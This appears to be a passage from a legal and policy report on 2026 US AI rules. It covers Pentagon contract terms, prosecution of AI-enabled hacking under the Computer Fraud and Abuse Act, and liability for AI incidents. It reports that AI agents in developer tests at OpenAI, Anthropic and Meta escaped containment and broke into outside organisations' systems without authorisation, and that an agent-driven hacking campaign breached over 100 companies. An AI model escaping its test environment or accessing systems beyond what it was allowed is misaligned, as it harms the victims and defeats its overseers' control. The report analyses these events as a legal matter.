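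By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 13 November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the ruling as still under challenge. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the 2018 act, whatever the California court decided about the other law.

### Developers that don't need the business

Purchasing rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. A developer with no Pentagon agreements would have no duties under section 1513, however capable its models. When the Pentagon shut out Anthropic, which built Mythos, it gave up a way to influence how the company protects its model weights.

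The rules may still affect security elsewhere. Crowell & Moring expects that the Pentagon's buying power could make its terms an industry standard. This is plausible because isolating a developer's main weights for the Pentagon would protect them for everyone else too. But a company might train a separate government model and argue that the strict rules cover only that one. The Pentagon should write its terms to cover any model that the government version is derived from.

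The threat of losing a contract may also be weak. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million contract equals 4% of one year's sales, and the money may be paid over several years. If protection against foreign intelligence services cost more than the contract was worth, the company might decline it. The Pentagon would then have to choose between model quality and security.

Strict terms can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over more contracts. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes the new requirements as both a risk and an opportunity for companies that sell AI to the defence and intelligence agencies. Start-ups are more likely to see them as a risk. S. 5601's thresholds exempt most small companies, while section 1513 has no minimum size and relies on the Pentagon to tailor the rules. The Pentagon could help by paying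 for secure computers that several small suppliers can share instead of building their own.

### Terms that serve other ends

An administration can also use contracts to enforce its other policies. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for contract terms based on the administration's "unbiased AI" principles, which require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor gets 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may break the rules.

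The Pentagon's AI contract templates carry out a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that the memo tells agencies to write the principles for unbiased LLMs into contracts, so that they can end a contract for default if the supplier refuses to fix a violation. Some of the required information could also help with security, because officials may ask about a model's training, tests and safeguards. But "neutral" is hard to define, and officials could examine a supplier's answers unusually closely if it has displeased them.

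Congress enacted section 1513 one week after the budget office issued that memo. By the end of October, Pentagon buyers had standard contract wording on the political neutrality of chatbots, but they apparently had none yet under section 1513 on protecting chatbot weights from theft.

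## Prosecuting the use of AI to break into computers

Contract terms bind only the companies that sign them. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 relies on criminal law, which also covers hackers who have signed no contract.

### What section 4 changes

The Attorney General must prioritize enforcing federal criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer, or who uses AI during a break-in to further another crime. The text in the Federal Register names three statutes and adds "all other applicable Federal criminal laws".

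Section 4 may change which cases investigators spend time on, but it creates no new offence and does not lengthen any sentence. Prosecutors could have brought the same charges before Trump signed the order. The section also sets no deadline, provides no money and does not require the Justice Department to report how many cases it brings.

Some lawyers describe a larger effect. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) warns AI companies that they may face liability that "did not exist just a few months ago". Charges may well have become more likely, but section 4 applies only to people who access a computer "illegally", and the older statutes still determine what is illegal.

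### The three statutes and the mental state they require

Section 1028 of Title 18 covers identity fraud, such as using another person's details to commit a crime. Section 1343 covers wire fraud, which is a scheme to cheat people out of money or property using electronic communication, and carries a maximum of 20 years in prison in most cases. Section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers hacking. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because the fraud laws reached only some computer crimes, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of an older government manual.

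For the basic hacking offence in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

1. accessed a "protected" computer, which covers almost any machine connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce;
2. had no authorisation, or had some and used it to get information that was off limits;
3. obtained information by doing so;
4. acted intentionally.

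Other parts of section 1030 deal with fraud and damage.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Intentional access | 1 year; 5 years if done for gain, to further another crime, or for information worth over $5,000 |
| Fraud through access | Knowing access and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Damage by sending code or commands | Knowing transmission and intent to damage | 10 years if the harm is serious; up to life if it causes death |
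| Reckless damage after a break-in | Intentional access, recklessness about the damage | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| Any other damage and loss after a break-in | Intentional access | 1 year |

In the fourth row, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the break-in must still be intentional. "Damage" means impairing data or a system, so an intruder who copies a file and leaves it intact may not have caused any.

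Justice Department policy is explicit about intent, requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

### A person who directs an agent to break in

In autumn 2026 a researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into the sites of over 100 companies, including Deere and Cummins, according to the Reuters investigation in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The researcher estimated that running the models cost $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

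Section 1030 easily covers this case, but prosecutors would have to find out who the hacker is. The hacker wanted the agents to enter computers without permission, and it makes no difference that software did the work. Arguing that the agents chose which sites to persist with wouldn't help, because the hacker meant to get into any site they could breach. If the hacker was after money, the maximum sentence for taking information rises to five years for each offence, and a scheme to use stolen card data would add wire fraud.

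Authorisation is harder to judge when a person sends an agent to a site where they have an account. In March a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop (Wu, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the customer's device or the AI company's system contacts the website. A website owner who objects to a customer's agent may therefore have to rely on contract terms instead of hacking law.

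### A state group beyond the reach of US courts

On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX against systems connected to several US agencies, including the FBI's crime database and systems at the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November without blaming China, and that China denies involvement. Investigators had not established whether the intruders took anything particularly sensitive.

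If the suspicion is correct, the legal elements would again be easy to prove. Section 1030 exempts authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not by foreign ones. Prosecutors therefore treat as a crime what their own government does abroad. Trump came close to acknowledging this when he said "We spy on China, they spy on us" in response to a question about Chinese espionage.

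The practical difficulty is bringing defendants to trial. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals over years of hacking for China's security services. *US charges Chinese hackers* (Lyngaas, 2025) reported that none was in US custody. Finansavisen's *USA avslører storstilt kinesisk hackeroperasjon* (2025) noted that China was unlikely to hand them over, but that they risked arrest if they travelled to the United States or an allied country.

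### Agents that break in without being told to

A break-in that nobody ordered had no close precedent until July 2026, when OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Its agents got out of the test environment on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, on 11 July.

Cohen and colleagues say the attack involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. California's later complaint describes about 700 agents acting over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contacted law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).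 OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July.

The known harm was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

Other developers soon had incidents to report:

- **Anthropic** reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of them had not noticed. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.
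- **Meta** disclosed a break-in by one of its models within weeks. LawAI, a research institute, lists it alongside a containment failure at the UK's AI Security Institute, so even a government tester had trouble.
- **Google** is also among the companies whose models have carried out unauthorised hacks, according to Johnson.

### Whether the developers committed a crime

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued at a Senate hearing that the July breach should be treated as a crime. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it. He is right that a person who did the same things would almost certainly be charged.

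The comparison does not address whose intent counts, which a court would have to decide. Section 1030 expressly covers firms, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. The law does not treat software as having intent, and no human at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's computer-crime unit on cybersecurity, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

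Ohm's comparison would also give different results for different companies. Techdirt notes that in some of Anthropic's tests, the models were told that everything around them was simulated. An employee who had been told the same thing would have a good defence, because they would not have known that the computers were real or that they lacked permission to access them.

To get around the problem of intent, Cohen and colleagues argue that switching off safeguards and leaving a highly capable model with a route to the internet could count as recklessness. That describes OpenAI's conduct fairly well, but under section 1030, recklessness matters only after an intentional break-in. Their argument would work if a court decided that running the test was itself intentional access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI meant to do something very different.

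Both they and Schneier compare the case to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across university and military computers in 1988. Schneier calls it another experiment that escaped the lab. But Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet and designed it to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, though it did so badly. Morris misjudged how much damage his program would do, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required intent only for the access, not the damage.

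Repeated incidents make it harder for AI companies to claim surprise. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. Knowing that agents might escape is still different from knowing that they have, and a prosecutor would have a much stronger case with evidence that an employee saw agents inside someone else's system and let them continue. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them could decide a criminal case.

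Congress could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly run an automated program that enters other people's computers. Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because computer-crime statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology. An offence that covered any automated program, from a simple worm to an AI agent, would meet that objection.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

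Victims can sue under section 1030, but they have to prove a violation, which raises the same problem with intent. The section also rules out claims for negligently designed software. Ordinary negligence suits look more promising. The company that built, tested or deployed the agent would be liable if it failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that more incidents would make the harm easier to foresee. Kajunju's argument is stronger in a negligence suit than in a criminal trial.

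Most of the official pressure on OpenAI has come from outside the criminal courts.

- **August 2026:** A coalition of 15 states demands answers from OpenAI. On 24 August Alabama announces a subpoena.
- **September:** Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the breach, according to Axios. A Senate hearing at the end of the month takes evidence from Ohm.
- **30 September:** An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms to Reuters that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.
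- **October:** California serves OpenAI with a subpoena.
- **16 November:** California sues.

Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. The agency could still treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and some of the experts Johnson interviewed favour that approach.

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. To win, he does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The company's reply, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, is a fair complaint about consistency but a weak defence.

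The complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI reported losing control of agents during tests, though these reports do not establish that each was an attack. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each occasion counted once against the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be about $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The state may count violations differently, for instance by including misleading statements. Court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits would be more serious. The state requests both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

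### Prosecutions since June

The Justice Department does not appear to have publicly tied any charge to section 4 by early December. Its recent hacking cases began long before the order. In August 2026, Cyprus extradited Searzhudin Aktulaev, a Russian accused of sending malware to about 80,000 freelancers. Help Net Security's *Russian man indicted for spreading malware to 80,000 freelancers* (2026) dates the alleged crimes to 2016 and 2017, well before AI agents could have helped.

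The case shows how prosecutors combine the laws listed in section 4. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026), the charges include damaging computers, identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and the conspiracy charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison.

Six months is a short time to investigate a hacker and bring charges, so the lack of cases does not prove that prosecutors have ignored the order. But section 4 requires no reporting, so the public may never know whether it prompted a case or prosecutors would have brought that case anyway.

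### Whether prosecution deters anyone

Deterrence depends on hackers expecting to be caught, and many have little reason to. Aktulaev reached an American court almost nine years after the last of his alleged crimes, and state hackers may never reach one. AI also lowers the skill and money that an attack requires, so an arrest removes less capacity than it used to. According to the FBI, China's hackers for hire charged between $10,000 and $75,000 to break into one email account. Email accounts and company websites are different targets, but at $50 a break-in, someone can quickly replace an arrested hacker. The threat of prosecution also cannot deter a developer from a break-in it did not intend.

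Prosecutors can reply that a criminal case achieves a lot even without a trial. In March 2026, American authorities and foreign partners seized, with court authorization, the control systems of four botnets (networks of hijacked devices). One, KimWolf, had infected over a million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested its alleged operator in Ottawa on an American extradition request. Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* lists German police and more than a dozen technology companies among those who helped.

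Charges can also support other penalties. An indictment unsealed in July 2026 accuses three Russians and two companies of renting out servers to cybercriminals. The United States had already imposed sanctions on all five, and it is offering up to $10 million for information about their links to foreign governments, according to Townhall's *Russian Nationals Charged in Sprawling Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* (2026). These measures don't require Russia's help, and they make it riskier to do business with the accused. Hackers who rent servers from them have to look elsewhere.

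The reply is convincing for criminal gangs, which need servers, payments and customers, but weaker for a state service with its own equipment and budget. For both, the evidence a case produces may matter more than the sentence. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that automated attacks leave noisy traces even when they succeed. Investigators found KimWolf's alleged operator through account, payment and message records obtained by legal process. An AI company may hold similar records on a customer who uses its model to hack, but no such records will exist if the hacker runs a downloaded model on their own computer.
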